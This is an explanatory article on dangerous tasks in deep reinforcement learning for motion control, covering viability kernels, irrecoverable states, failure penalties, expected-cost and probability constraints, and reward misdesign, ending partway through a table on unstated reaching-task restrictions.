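# Dangerous tasks in deep reinforcement learning for motion control: how they are specified and why standard policies handle them poorly

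## What makes a motion task dangerous for a learned controller?

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller acts in a simulator or on a real machine and receives a numerical score, and a learning algorithm adjusts the controller to make high-scoring actions more likely. In deep reinforcement learning, the controller is a neural network. Researchers in robotics and computer animation use this method to make machines and simulated bodies walk, balance and handle objects. Most of the tasks they test it on tolerate mistakes, but in a dangerous task the controller can make an error that no later action can repair, such as releasing an arrow with poor aim or letting a car get too close to a wall to stop.

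### How the controller learns

The standard description of the problem is a Markov decision process. At each time step the system is in a *state* s, such as the positions and velocities of a robot's joints. The controller picks an *action* a, such as a torque for each motor. Physics then produces the next state, and a reward function returns a number r, the *reward*, such as the distance the robot moved forward in that step. In *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control*, Duan, Chen and colleagues (2016) write the process as a tuple (S, A, P, r, ρ₀, γ, T): the possible states, the possible actions, the transition probabilities, the reward function, the distribution of starting states, the discount factor and the number of steps in an episode.

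The *discount factor* γ, usually a little below 1, shrinks rewards that arrive later. Adding up the shrunken rewards gives the *return*:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. The *policy*, π(a|s), maps a state to an action or to a distribution over actions. Training adjusts the network weights to maximize the expected return, which is the return averaged over starting states and all randomness during the episode, including the policy's own.

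That randomness is deliberate, because a policy without it would repeat itself and learn very little. When actions are continuous quantities like torques or angles, the network typically outputs the mean μ(s) of a normal (Gaussian) distribution, and the action is drawn from that distribution, a ~ N(μ(s), σ²). The scatter around the mean is called *exploration noise*. Some draws turn out better than the mean, and the algorithm moves the mean towards them.

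Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), introduced by Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, is one of the two algorithms usually chosen first. It alternates between collecting a batch of experience with the current policy and making several optimisation passes over that batch. For each action, PPO computes the ratio of the new policy's probability to the old one's and clips that ratio, for example to between 0.8 and 1.2, so that a larger change in a single update does not further improve the objective.

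Soft actor-critic (SAC) reuses stored experience and has a second network that estimates the return following each action. It maximises reward plus a bonus for entropy, a measure of how spread out the action distribution is, so the policy tries to succeed "while acting as randomly as possible" (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018, *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*). A temperature setting determines the bonus's weight. A *standard policy* is one that a common algorithm such as SAC trains to maximise expected return, with no separate treatment of safety.

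### Why balancing and running forgive noise

The benchmark by Duan and colleagues has 31 tasks, ranging from balancing a pole on a cart to making a simulated humanoid run forward as quickly as possible. Schulman and colleagues tested PPO on seven tasks of the same family, including a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and two inverted pendulums. They scored each run by its average total reward over the last 100 episodes.

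When a policy balancing a pole on a cart pushes slightly too hard to the left, the pole tips. The new tilt shows up in the state a fraction of a second later, and the next push corrects it. The error barely reduces the total reward, which is summed over many steps. In *Learning High-Risk High-Precision Motion Control*, Kim, Kirjonen and Hämäläinen (2022) criticize the field on this point, arguing that a policy can earn high returns in locomotion and balancing with noisy actions because later actions compensate. A high score on these tasks is therefore weak evidence that a policy can act precisely when a task requires it.

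Hoppers and walkers do fall in the ordinary benchmarks. Duan and colleagues penalised falling, and they noted that early in training the robots can settle into poor solutions such as standing still at the origin or slowly diving forward. But once a policy runs tolerably well, a single error of ordinary size rarely decides the outcome.

### Irreversible outcomes and narrow tolerance

Shooting an arrow is a clear example of a task with an *irreversible outcome*. Kim and colleagues mention it along with striking a sculpture with a chisel, because the controller has little or no influence on what happens after either action is over. Any noise in the arrow's release therefore directly affects the result.

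Irreversible actions become dangerous when the task also has a *narrow tolerance for error*. Throwing a stone into a lake is irreversible but needs no precision. If the target is instead 10 cm wide and 20 m away, a throw aimed at the centre can be off by only about 0.14° to either side and still hit. Suppose a policy's mean aim is perfect, but its exploration noise has a standard deviation of 1°, which would be trivial in a running task. Only about 11% of its shots land within the width of the target, so the policy scores poorly despite its perfect mean.

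"Irreversible" also has a weaker meaning in the literature. *Leave no Trace* (2017) describes a method that trains a second policy to return the robot to a set of safe starting states. The method counts a state as irreversible when this reset policy has failed to return the robot over N episodes, and the experimenter must then step in with a "hard" reset. The test is only an approximation, since a better reset policy might have succeeded. It would also count a state as irreversible if a ball had rolled harmlessly under a cupboard, so tasks where robots can fall or cars can crash need a stricter definition.

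### Irrecoverable states

Many motion tasks have states that the system must never enter, such as when the robot is on the ground, the arm has hit a person, or the wheels are over the edge. These states form the *failure set*, F. Designers can usually write it down easily, and they build it into the task through a penalty for failing or a limit on unsafe events.

Keeping out of F one step at a time is not enough, as Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) point out in *Safe Value Functions*, because there may be states that have not failed but from which failure is no longer avoidable. They take the remedy from viability theory, a branch of mathematics about which systems can stay within bounds. The *viability kernel* is the set of all states from which failure can still be avoided for ever:

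V = { s : some policy keeps the trajectory that starts at s outside F at all times }

An *irrecoverable state* is a state outside both F and V. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) gives an equivalent definition in terms of actions, as a state that is not itself a violation but from which every possible sequence of actions leads to one. V is the largest set within which a controller can stay safe, and a trajectory that leaves it fails within finite time.

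For example, suppose a cart rolls at 10 m/s towards the edge of a platform, and its brakes can decelerate it by at most 5 m/s². Its stopping distance is v²/(2 × 5) = 100/10 = 10 m. If only 8 m remain, the cart has not yet failed, since it is still on the platform and undamaged, but no amount of braking can keep it there. Under full braking, it reaches the edge after (10 − 4.5)/5 ≈ 1.1 s, still moving at √(100 − 2 × 5 × 8) = √20, or about 4.5 m/s. With gentler braking, it goes over sooner and faster.

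Let d be the distance to the edge and v the speed towards it. In this system, the failure states are those with d < 0, and the viability kernel is every state with d ≥ v²/10. The irrecoverable states lie in between, where 0 ≤ d < v²/10. The width of that region grows with the square of the speed, from 40 cm at 2 m/s to 40 m at 20 m/s.

Whether a state is irrecoverable depends on the machine and its surroundings, so no policy appears in the formulas. Brakes that decelerate it at 6.25 m/s² would stop the same cart in exactly 8 m. *Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* (2023) uses the example of a fast car on a low-friction surface that hits an obstacle despite maximum braking, but might have stopped in time on a dry road. In *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (2024), the car is moving at 80 km/h with the curb 1 m away, and stopping in time would take a deceleration of about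 25 times gravity.

Legged robots have no such simple formula, but the idea fits them well. *Modular Safety-Critical Control of Legged Robots* (2023) treats safe walking as a question of viability rather than Lyapunov stability, a common test in control engineering that asks, roughly, whether a system returns to an equilibrium after a disturbance. Under the viability criterion, a robot that staggers sideways and never resumes its former gait is still safe as long as it can keep going. A robot that has begun to tip over has already left the kernel, even if only its feet are touching the ground.

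Designers know F but seldom know V. The kernel V follows from F and the physics, so finding it takes a model of the physics and a search over what every action could lead to. The usual computation lays a grid over the states. With ten grid points per variable, the grid has 100 cells for the cart's two variables and 10²⁰ for a robot with twenty. *Beyond Basins of Attraction* (2018) describes the general case as intractable for this reason.

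Random disturbances complicate the definition further. If they can be arbitrarily large, one will eventually knock over any robot, so V as defined above is empty. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a weaker definition, in which a state is viable if some policy avoids failure for T steps with probability at least 1 − δ. The designer has to choose T and δ, so the boundary between viable and non-viable states depends partly on how much risk the designer accepts.

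Papers define "safe" differently, so a claim that a controller visited only safe states can mean different things in different papers. Eisele and colleagues call every state outside F safe, including that of a robot that has stumbled beyond recovery but has not yet hit the ground. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* reserves the word for states from which the system can avoid failure indefinitely, and Thomas and colleagues likewise count irrecoverable states as unsafe.

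### The delay between mistake and failure

The cart with 8 m left can no longer avoid going over the edge, but it stays on the platform for another 1.1 s. If its controller acts ten times a second, the cart goes over during the twelfth step. *Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* calls a state *k-irrecoverable* if failure is certain within k steps whatever the controller does, so the cart's state is 12-irrecoverable.

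The actions just before a failure may all have been right, which complicates learning. A policy that started braking at 8 m and braked as hard as it could made no mistake in the last eleven steps. Its mistake was letting the cart pass the 10 m mark at full speed, which had no visible effect at the time.

In *Learning from Outside the Viability Kernel*, Heim and Spröwitz (2018) simulated a runner as a point mass on a springy leg. The controller makes one decision per hop, the angle at which the leg meets the ground. The runner's state is the fraction of its energy at the top of each hop that is potential rather than kinetic. When this fraction is at least 0.675, some landing angle always lets the runner continue. Below 0.675, every permitted angle either makes it fall at once or makes the next hop lower, so it can take several more steps but will eventually fall. The system is simple enough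 that Heim and Spröwitz could try every combination of state and angle and map the viability kernel, the set of states from which the runner can keep going, exactly.

Thomas and colleagues observe that for a car, the delay between entering an irrecoverable state and failing is at most the time it takes to come to a complete stop. For the cart at 10 m/s, that is 2 s. They assume more generally that some fixed number of steps H* covers the delay from any irrecoverable state. Their method depends on this assumption, because it means that a controller that can predict H* steps ahead can detect every such failure in advance. The assumption is reasonable for braking and falling, but it would not hold for a system that can take arbitrarily long to fail after failure becomes unavoidable. Even where it holds, prediction errors accumulate as the horizon grows.

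### How tolerance shrinks near the boundary

Tolerance also varies between states within one task. Suppose the cart is still rolling at 10 m/s and can accelerate or brake at up to 5 m/s², with the controller choosing an action every tenth of a second. The table gives the actions that keep the cart inside the viability kernel after the next step.

| Distance to the edge | Actions that keep the cart recoverable | Share of all possible actions |
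|---|---|---|
| 12 m | anything from full braking to accelerating at 4.8 m/s² | 98% |
| 11 m | any braking, or coasting | 50% |
| 10.5 m | braking at 2.5 m/s² or more | 25% |
| 10 m | full braking only | a single action |
| 8 m | none | 0% |

At 10 m/s the cart travels from 12 m to 10 m in a fifth of a second, so within two decisions it goes from a state where almost any action is safe to one where only a single exact action is. *A Learnable Safety Measure* (2019) proposes measuring the safety of a state by how many of the available actions keep the system inside the kernel. Unlike a yes-or-no boundary, this measure gives the controller a warning, so it can keep its distance without knowing exactly where the boundary is.

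The measure also describes both the arrow and the cart. Only a small fraction of the archer's actions is acceptable from the start, while the cart has many acceptable actions until shortly before it has none.

### Rewards that are highest near the edge

When safe behavior also earns high reward, the boundary of the kernel hardly matters, because a good policy gains nothing by approaching it. Luo and Ma (2022), in *Learning Barrier Certificates*, built tasks in which safety and reward conflict, and one pair of these tasks isolates the effect of that conflict.

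Both tasks use the same pendulum, a pole held up by a motor, and the same failure set, which the pole enters when it leans more than 1.5 radians (about 86°) from the vertical. In the task *Upright*, the reward is highest when the pole stands straight. In *Tilt*, it is highest when the pole leans at about 24°, the largest angle at which the motor can still hold it. Luo and Ma remark that a learner easily overshoots this angle. If the pole is at rest between 24° and 86°, the motor is too weak to stop it from falling, but the pole is not yet in the failure set the designer specified.

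Their cart-pole task *Move* has a similar conflict. The reward is the square of the cart's distance from the centre of its track, and the episode fails if the cart goes beyond 0.9 units or the pole leans more than about 11°. The policy therefore gets the most reward by keeping the cart just inside the limit. *Upright* and *Tilt* have the same body, motor and failure set, so the danger in *Tilt* must come from the reward. Calling a robot or an environment dangerous is imprecise unless one also says what the controller is rewarded for.

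### Danger in training and danger in use

In the earlier example, the cart at 10.5 m must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more. If the policy's mean action is to brake at 3 m/s², executing the mean keeps the cart recoverable for at least one more step. Training adds exploration noise, and with a standard deviation of 1 m/s² the cart brakes too weakly to stay recoverable about 30% of the time. The noise therefore makes a network that is safe in use dangerous in training. Luo and Ma's method separates use from exploration, with a deterministic policy that outputs the mean and a noisy version of it for exploring.

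Safety during training and safety of the finished policy need different evidence. A finished policy that never fails may have fallen thousands of times during training. Many safe-learning methods learn what is unsafe by comparing trajectories that failed with ones that did not, so they need failures. Luo and Ma report that even on a simple inverted pendulum, such methods needed at least 80 unsafe trajectories. Eisele and colleagues aim for safety during training, which is harder because the controller must avoid failure before it has learned how.

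A fall during training can break a real robot, but in simulation it only wastes some computing time. Heim and Spröwitz argue that doomed states are even worth visiting on purpose. They trained their runner from 50 random initial policies, once with every episode starting inside the viability kernel and once with some episodes starting outside it. Including the outside starts produced 60% more successful runs. A clumsy policy that fell immediately from viable states could often manage another hop from a doomed one, which gave the algorithm something to learn from. Increasing the exploration noise helped much less. More noise helps a bad policy find good actions but spoils the actions of a good policy, which is also a problem for the cart.

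This runner was a toy model whose state was a single number, and Heim and Spröwitz name damage to the robot as a major drawback. One way to avoid that damage during training is to train in simulation and transfer the policy to the robot. This moves the danger from training to use, because the policy has learned to stay inside the simulator's kernel. If the real floor is more slippery than the simulated one, the robot cannot recover from some states that were recoverable in simulation.

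### Two meanings of a dangerous task

"Dangerous task" has no single agreed definition. The closest thing to a common label is "high-risk", which adds confusion because researchers use it for different risks. In motion control, Kim and colleagues call their problems "high-risk and high-precision", while Luo and Ma call theirs "high-risk, high-reward".

For Kim and colleagues, a task is dangerous when it demands *one-shot precision*. The policy observes a state, takes one action and receives a score. In their billiards experiments they set the discount factor to zero, because nothing after the shot counts. There is no later state from which to recover, so the viability kernel is of little use here. The danger depends on the shape of the *reward landscape*, the reward plotted over states and actions, whose peaks are the good actions in each state. In these tasks the peaks are thin, so a miss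 earns almost no reward, even if it harms no one. The learner's main problem is to find the peak and then stay on it.

In the other sense, the danger lies in *failure avoidance*. Luo and Ma, Massiani and colleagues, and most other safe-learning researchers mean danger in this sense. The policy acts hundreds or thousands of times, most of its actions are not critical, and it succeeds if it never enters the failure set. The controller needs foresight more than accuracy, because it can be rather imprecise and still do well if it keeps away from the boundary of the kernel.

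Evidence that a method handles danger in one sense does not by itself show that it handles the other. Looking ahead to avoid states that lead to failure does not help an archer hit a target. A method that can find the narrow range of actions that earns high reward may still drive a cart past the point where it can stop in time. Some tasks are dangerous in both senses. A robot crossing stepping stones must place each foot within a few centimetres and reach each stone with a speed and posture that let it get to the next.

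## How is danger written into a task, and when does the reward still favour it?

A standard policy is trained only to maximise return, so a failure set has no effect on it until the designer connects that set to the training signal. Designers usually do this by ending the episode at failure, subtracting a penalty, limiting the expected total cost of unsafe events, or imposing a constraint at every step. These methods allow very different amounts of failure, and under some of them the policy with the highest return falls or crashes.

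### Ending the episode at failure

The simplest way to write danger into a task is to end the episode as soon as the system enters the failure set, so a robot that falls collects no more reward. If it would otherwise have earned 1 per step indefinitely, then with a discount factor of 0.99 it loses a discounted reward of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

Ending the episode when the robot falls deters falling only if the robot would get a positive return by continuing. Suppose a designer wants a robot to cross a room quickly and gives it −1 for every step until it arrives. A careful crossing takes 60 steps and has a discounted return of about −45. A robot that falls over after five steps has a return of about −4.9, so the optimal policy falls over as soon as it can. Any reward that consists mainly of penalties, such as those for energy use or distance from a target, can have this problem.

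Positive rewards don't entirely remove the incentive to behave dangerously. A robot that fails loses the reward it would have earned in the rest of the episode, regardless of how much damage the failure does. If only three steps are left, a robot that dives for a bonus and fails loses almost no future reward.

### Penalising failure

With a *failure penalty*, the designer subtracts a number p from the reward when the system enters the failure set. Engineers have mostly chosen p by trial and error. Massiani and colleagues worked out when a penalty is guaranteed to produce a safe policy.

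They compare two problems. In the constrained problem, the only admissible policies are those that keep the system out of the failure set for ever, and the best of them is the one with the highest return. In the *penalised problem* every policy is admissible, and the objective is

G − p·γ^(t_f)

where G is the return without the penalty and t_f is the step at which the system fails. For a policy that never fails, the penalty term is zero. Massiani and colleagues ask when the optimal policies of the penalised problem also solve the constrained one.

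Like Thomas and colleagues, they assume that once a system has left the viability kernel, it fails within some fixed number of steps T_f.

Under this assumption, there is a finite threshold p*. For any penalty above p*, every optimal policy of the penalised problem avoids failure from every state in the kernel and achieves the highest return of any safe policy. Raising the penalty further does not lower this return, because a policy that stays inside the kernel never incurs the penalty.

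The threshold comes from comparing the best case after leaving the kernel with the worst case after staying. Let R be the highest reward available in one step outside the kernel. A system that has left collects at most R per step and fails within T_f steps, so its value is at most

R(1 − γ^(T_f+1))/(1 − γ) − p·γ^(T_f)

Now let r_out be the highest reward for a step that leaves the kernel, r_in the lowest reward for a step that stays inside, and v_min the lowest value of any state in the kernel under the best safe policy. Leaving is always a mistake if

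r_out + γ·(value after leaving) < r_in + γ·v_min

Putting the bound into this condition and solving for p gives the threshold:

p* = [ R(1 − γ^(T_f+1))/(1 − γ) + (r_out − r_in)/γ − v_min ] / γ^(T_f)

If R and r_out are both 1, r_in and v_min are both 0, and failure follows within 10 steps, the threshold depends only on the discount factor.

| Discount factor γ | Numerator (what leaving can gain) | Weight of a penalty 10 steps away, γ¹⁰ | Threshold p* |
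|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 11.5 | 0.904 | 12.7 |
| 0.9 | 8.0 | 0.349 | 22.9 |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 0.00098 | 4,095 |

### Why short-sighted policies need huge penalties

A lower discount factor shrinks the penalty more than the rewards for leaving the kernel, because the rewards start at once while the penalty may arrive only at the end. With γ = 0.5, the gain from leaving falls to about a third of its value at 0.99, but a penalty ten steps away loses 99.9% of its weight. A penalty of 4,095 then counts for about 4 when the agent decides whether to leave, just enough to cancel the gain.

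Thomas and colleagues derived a similar threshold for a different kind of penalty. In their version a failed system stays failed and receives −C at every later step, and a safe policy is optimal if

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^(H*) − r_max

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards and H* is the longest delay before an unavoidable failure. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a delay of 10 steps, C must exceed about 0.11 at a discount of 0.99, 1.9 at 0.9 and 1,023 at 0.5. The numbers are smaller because the system pays C repeatedly, but they grow for the same reason.

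The delay matters as much as the discount. Massiani and colleagues therefore recommend that if one doomed state leads to another, the designer should penalise the earlier one. If a walking robot is certain to hit the ground once its body tilts past some angle, the designer can apply the penalty at that angle instead of at impact. In the example with γ = 0.5, cutting the delay from 10 steps to 5 lowers the threshold from 4,095 to 127.

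The controller's frequency also changes the delay, because T_f is measured in steps, not seconds. A fall that takes one second lasts 10 steps at 10 decisions per second and 50 steps at 50 per second. With γ = 0.9 and the same rewards per step, the penalty must be about 2,150 for the faster controller, compared with 22.9 for the slower one. A penalty that worked in one published experiment may therefore be far too small in another that looks almost the same.

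Moving the discount factor closer to 1 can raise the threshold, as an example from Massiani and colleagues shows. A robot stands on a shelf of length 1 and moves at a speed of 0.2. It receives −1 per unit of time on the shelf, +1 while falling off the ledge, and 0 once it reaches the far end, where it can rest. The fall takes one unit of time. They write the discount as a time constant τ, the delay after which a reward's weight shrinks to 37%, so a larger τ means a discount factor closer to 1. By their formula, the threshold drops from about 59 for τ = 0.2 to 4.4 for τ = 1, then rises to 5.4 for τ = 10. A long horizon gives full weight to the negative rewards on the walk to the far end, which makes the fall look better by comparison.

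### Task rewards can work against safety

The shelf's reward is deliberately perverse, but rewards that look reasonable can also raise the threshold. Massiani and colleagues simulated a simplified satellite that must use a small thruster to hold a height of 10. It fails if it drops to 1 and crashes, or climbs to 15 and loses radio contact. They computed the optimal values on a grid with a discount factor of 0.6.

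When the satellite earned 1 for resting exactly at the target and 0 everywhere else, any penalty above zero was enough, because success requires staying in the kernel and so the reward already favours avoiding failure. But such a reward is hard to learn from, because a policy that hasn't yet reached the target gets no signal from it. Designers therefore often add rewards for partial progress, which is called *reward shaping*.

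When the satellite instead earned 1 for being within one unit of the target height at any speed, the required penalty rose to 111, because it could now collect reward while passing through that height too fast to avoid failure. Another version subtracted reward for high speed and thruster use. The penalty then had to be at least 136, because some recoverable states now had lower values than states where failure was unavoidable. The designer intended both changes to help the satellite learn, but they also made failure more attractive.

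### Where the theorem stops

The guarantee applies to optimal policies, and training a neural network may not find one. When values are computed exactly, the penalty lowers the values of states outside the kernel and doesn't change those inside. A network represents both with the same weights, so very negative values outside the kernel can lower its estimates for states inside. Massiani and colleagues say that the proof no longer holds in this case, and leave open whether any finite penalty makes a neural-network policy safe.

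Large penalties also interfere with learning. A policy that has crashed a few times near a narrow gap may stop approaching it before finding the way through. Also, if a network has to predict values between −4,095 and 2, a 1% error on the penalty is about 41, which is far larger than any difference that matters to the task. Massiani and colleagues therefore expect the smallest sufficient penalty to be best in practice, even though in theory any larger one would also work.

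The proof also assumes deterministic physics and a return without the bonus for randomness that SAC adds. Massiani and colleagues expect the result to hold under limited disturbances if one replaces the kernel with the set of states from which a controller can avoid failure despite those disturbances. If there are no such states, every policy has some probability of failure, so the penalty always affects the objective, and they expect a large penalty to make the policy worse.

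### A collision penalty that left collisions

Andersson and Doherty (2019), in *Deep RL for Autonomous Robots*, tested a penalty on a problem they had made as easy as they could. A simulated robot had to stay near the centre of a 3 m square while up to three round obstacles, each 1 m wide, moved between random destinations. The robot had no inertia, chose its velocity directly ten times a second, and could move at 2 m/s, twice the obstacles' top speed.

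The reward was negative and fell with distance from the centre. A collision subtracted a further 500 times the overlap with the obstacle, where 1 meant complete overlap. An overlap of 20% subtracted 100 points, while standing a metre from the goal subtracted 1 point per step. Andersson and Doherty chose the factor of 500 so that moving away would always be better than a significant collision. They set the discount factor to 0.96, so a penalty 20 steps ahead still counts for 44% of its full value.

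They trained the policy with PPO. It learned quickly with fixed obstacles, but moving obstacles required at least ten times as much experience. After 40 million steps, the robot still had a hard collision, meaning an overlap above 20%, every five to ten minutes. Even with exploration noise switched off, it made some inexplicable choices, including ramming an obstacle in one case. Training for up to 120 million steps with more cautious settings helped only a little.

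The penalty was not obviously too small, so the problem more likely lies in the learning process. To test two possible causes, Andersson and Doherty reduced the task to one dimension with a single fixed obstacle covering the goal, so the robot had to get close without touching it. When they added random disturbances to the robot's motion, policies with little exploration noise learned much more slowly than policies with a lot. But exploration noise can itself push the robot into a collision, so it has to shrink before the policy can settle on the best behaviour.

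The other experiment started the robot near a poor solution in which it was stuck behind obstacles. Four out of five runs settled on that solution, even with strong exploration noise and a long planning horizon. A stuck robot fails to reach its goal, and if the obstacles move, one could also hit it.

This small study tested only one algorithm, and its obstacles moved randomly, so it doesn't meet the theorem's assumptions. Andersson and Doherty concede that an exhaustive search over PPO's settings might have found a safe policy. They believe one exists because networks trained to imitate a safe controller had handled harder versions of the problem. But the reward curve seemed to have levelled off after about 5 million steps, so a researcher who looked only at the curve could easily have concluded that training was finished.

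### Limiting expected cost

Instead of folding unsafe events into the reward, a designer can count them separately. A *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP) adds a cost function c(s, a) and a cost limit d to the usual definition. The problem becomes

maximise E[ Σ γᵗ r(s_t, a_t) ] subject to E[ Σ γᵗ c(s_t, a_t) ] ≤ d

where E is the average over episodes. The cost might be 1 for every step in which a robot touches an obstacle and 0 otherwise. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) attributes the popularity of this form partly to its close match with the return. The expected cost is a discounted sum just like the expected reward, so an algorithm that can estimate one can estimate the other.

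The limit applies to the average across episodes, not to each episode, as *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states about its own definition of safety. Suppose episodes last 1,000 steps, the limit is 25 and costs are undiscounted. A robot that touches an obstacle for 25 steps in every episode satisfies the limit. So does a robot that avoids contact for 39 episodes and then presses against a person for the whole of the fortieth. If costs are instead discounted by a factor of 0.99 per step, contact at step 500 counts for less than 1% as much as contact at the start.

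Some methods come with a high-probability guarantee, which is easy to misread. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* proves that, with high probability, every policy its method executes during learning meets the expected-cost limit. That probability is the chance that the learning procedure keeps the average cost within the limit, not the chance that a given episode is free of accidents.

Many algorithms enforce the limit with a *Lagrange multiplier* λ, which acts as a penalty weight that they adjust during training. They maximise the expected return minus λ times the expected cost, raising λ when the cost is above the limit and lowering it when the cost is below.

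When safety and reward conflict, a policy trained under a cost limit tends to incur about as much cost as the limit allows. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, trained policies on three simulated navigation tasks with limits of 20, 35 and 40. The final average costs were 20.7, 36.2 and 38.3. A designer who sets a limit of 20 should therefore expect an average cost of about 20, rather than one well below it.

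### Why a penalty cannot hold a small risk

Limiting the risk of failure to a value above zero is different from banning failure. Massiani and colleagues show this with an example that has two states, safe and failed. From the safe state, the controller can stay and earn nothing, or move to the failed state and earn a reward of 1. The discount factor is 0.1, and the discounted risk of failure must not exceed 0.01.

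Let θ be the probability of choosing to fail. Failure comes one step later, so the expected reward and the discounted risk are both 0.1θ. The best policy within the limit therefore has θ = 0.1, so it fails one time in ten.

Now replace the limit with a penalty p, which the controller pays one step after reaching the failed state. The objective becomes

0.1·θ·(1 − 0.1·p)

The expression in brackets is positive when p is below 10, so the best policy always fails, and negative when p is above 10, so the best policy never fails. At exactly 10 the objective is zero for every θ, so a policy that always fails scores the same as one that never does, and the objective does not favour θ = 0.1 over either.

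No penalty p makes the desired policy the only optimum. An algorithm that finds the correct Lagrange multiplier can therefore still end up with a policy that breaks the risk limit. This problem disappears when the permitted risk is zero, because the optimal policy then doesn't need to randomise between safe and unsafe actions. Penalties are thus better suited to forbidding failure than to allowing it 1% of the time.

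### Limits on probability and on every step

People often want to limit how often anything goes wrong at all, for example by requiring that a drone complete 99% of its flights without a collision. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write this as

P( s_t is in the safe set for every t from 0 to T ) ≥ 1 − δ

with δ = 0.01 for the drone. They point out that a suitable cost limit can imply this condition but is not equivalent to it. Suppose that one flight in a hundred goes wrong and the drone then scrapes along a wall for 500 steps. The flights meet the probability limit, but their expected cost is 5. If the first collision ends the episode and costs 1, without discounting, the two formulations coincide, because the expected cost is then simply the probability of a collision.

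A probability limit is harder to learn from, because each episode shows only whether a failure occurred. If the true failure rate is one in a thousand, a batch of 1,000 episodes has a 37% chance of containing no failures. Mestres and colleagues estimate how the failure probability changes with the network's weights. Among the updates that respect the limit, they then choose the one closest to the update that would be made for reward alone. They bound the violation during training by the bias of the estimates plus an error that shrinks as the number of episodes grows. They trained policies in simulation and ran them without further training on a Unitree G1 humanoid and a small Crazyflie drone. They acknowledge that the practical version of the method does not meet all the assumptions of the proof.

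The strictest form applies to every step of every episode:

c(s_t, a_t) ≤ d for all t

*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) gives a robot's torque limits and its minimum distance from obstacles as examples of constraints that the policy must satisfy regardless of randomness. It describes these as much harder than cumulative constraints for that reason. A standard policy's Gaussian exploration noise is unbounded, so some other mechanism must clip or override its actions. A distance constraint also has the problem of irrecoverable states, since a cart that can no longer avoid falling still satisfies "stay on the platform" until it goes over.

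*Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also describes an intermediate form, in which the total cost must stay under a threshold in every episode, not just on average. This suits damage that accumulates, where a machine can withstand only a limited amount in each run.

The table compares what these specifications leave open, apart from errors in learning.

| Specification | What it demands | What it still permits |
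|---|---|---|
| End the episode at failure | nothing directly | failing whenever the remaining reward is worth less than what failure gains |
| Failure penalty p | nothing directly | failing whenever the gain exceeds the discounted penalty |
| Expected-cost limit | average total cost of at most d | rare episodes with very high cost |
| Probability limit | no failure in at least a share 1 − δ of episodes | failures of any severity in the rest |
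| Total-cost limit in every episode | total cost of at most d each time | unsafe steps, up to the budget |
| Constraint at every step | cost of at most d at each step | any behaviour below that level, however long it lasts |

### Constraints or hand-tuned penalties?

The usual argument for constraints, made by Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) in *CRAX*, is that with a penalty the system designer has to balance performance against safety, whereas an algorithm with an explicit constraint can find the balance itself. A limit also has a meaning outside the algorithm. "At most one collision per hundred trips" remains the same requirement if the designer doubles all the rewards, while a penalty would have to double as well to have the same effect.

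Research on self-driving cars suggests that designers do this job badly. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviews 19 publications that use reinforcement learning for driving. One of its checks calculates how much risk a reward function allows. Suppose a completed trip earns 10, a crash earns −100 and staying parked earns 0. Driving then has a higher expected reward than staying parked as long as the car crashes on fewer than one trip in 11. Lowering that threshold to one crash in a million trips would require a penalty of about 10 million.

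Even the most risk-averse of the published reward functions that Knox and colleagues assessed would favour letting a car drive even if it crashed 2,000 times as often as drunk teenage drivers. The size of a penalty doesn't reveal this problem, since a penalty of 100 looks severe next to a reward of 10. They also found that 13 of the 19 publications rewarded rules of thumb, such as staying near the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian.

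The case for constraints is weaker when the designer wants no failures at all. By Massiani and colleagues' theorem, a sufficiently large penalty is then equivalent to the constraint, and it needs no special algorithm. A limit d on expected cost allows some failures unless d is zero. The designer must also still choose d, and 25 unsafe steps per episode may be as arbitrary as a penalty of 100.

Experiments with penalties for danger have given mixed results. In Tomilin and colleagues' benchmark, policies trained with costs subtracted from the reward were safe in 50% of environments. Policies trained with a Lagrange-multiplier method were safe in 96% but lost much of the reward. Massiani and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark in which penalty methods found policies that met the constraints and outperformed an algorithm designed for constrained problems.

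An algorithm can also estimate the penalty while learning the task. In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) use this approach to look for the *Minmax penalty*, the mildest penalty whose optimal policies minimise the probability of reaching an unsafe state, whatever the task rewards are. This penalty depends on how well actions control the outcome and on the environment's diameter, roughly how long it takes to get from one state to another. They also warn that too large a penalty slows training. This is compatible with Massiani and colleagues' finding that a larger penalty does no harm, which concerns the optimal policy and not the time needed to learn it.

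On balance, constraints have the clearest advantage over penalties when the designer can state an acceptable, non-zero level of risk. If failure is forbidden and follows soon after the mistake, a penalty can serve the same purpose, provided the designer checks its size against the discount factor, the delay and the rewards it has to outweigh.

### Restrictions nobody wrote down

A task's difficulty also depends on choices that designers may not think of as part of its specification. *How Much Do Unstated Problem Constraints Limit Deep Robotic Reinforcement Learning?* (Lewis, Moll and Kavraki, 2019) examines reaching, in which a robot arm must move its end to a target point. Common versions draw the target points from a limited region above a table, and papers often don't mention this restriction.

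Lewis and colleagues simulated a UR5, a commercial robot arm with six joints, and counted an attempt as successful if the end of the arm came within 10 cm of the target in two seconds. They used deep deterministic policy gradients (DDPG), a standard algorithm that learns a single action for each state. They kept the algorithm and its settings fixed and changed where the targets could be.

| Where the targets could be | Approximate success rate after training |
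|---|---|
| anywhere the arm can reach | 40% |
| no higher than 0.4 m | 20% |
| in a box that includes the robot's base | 20% |
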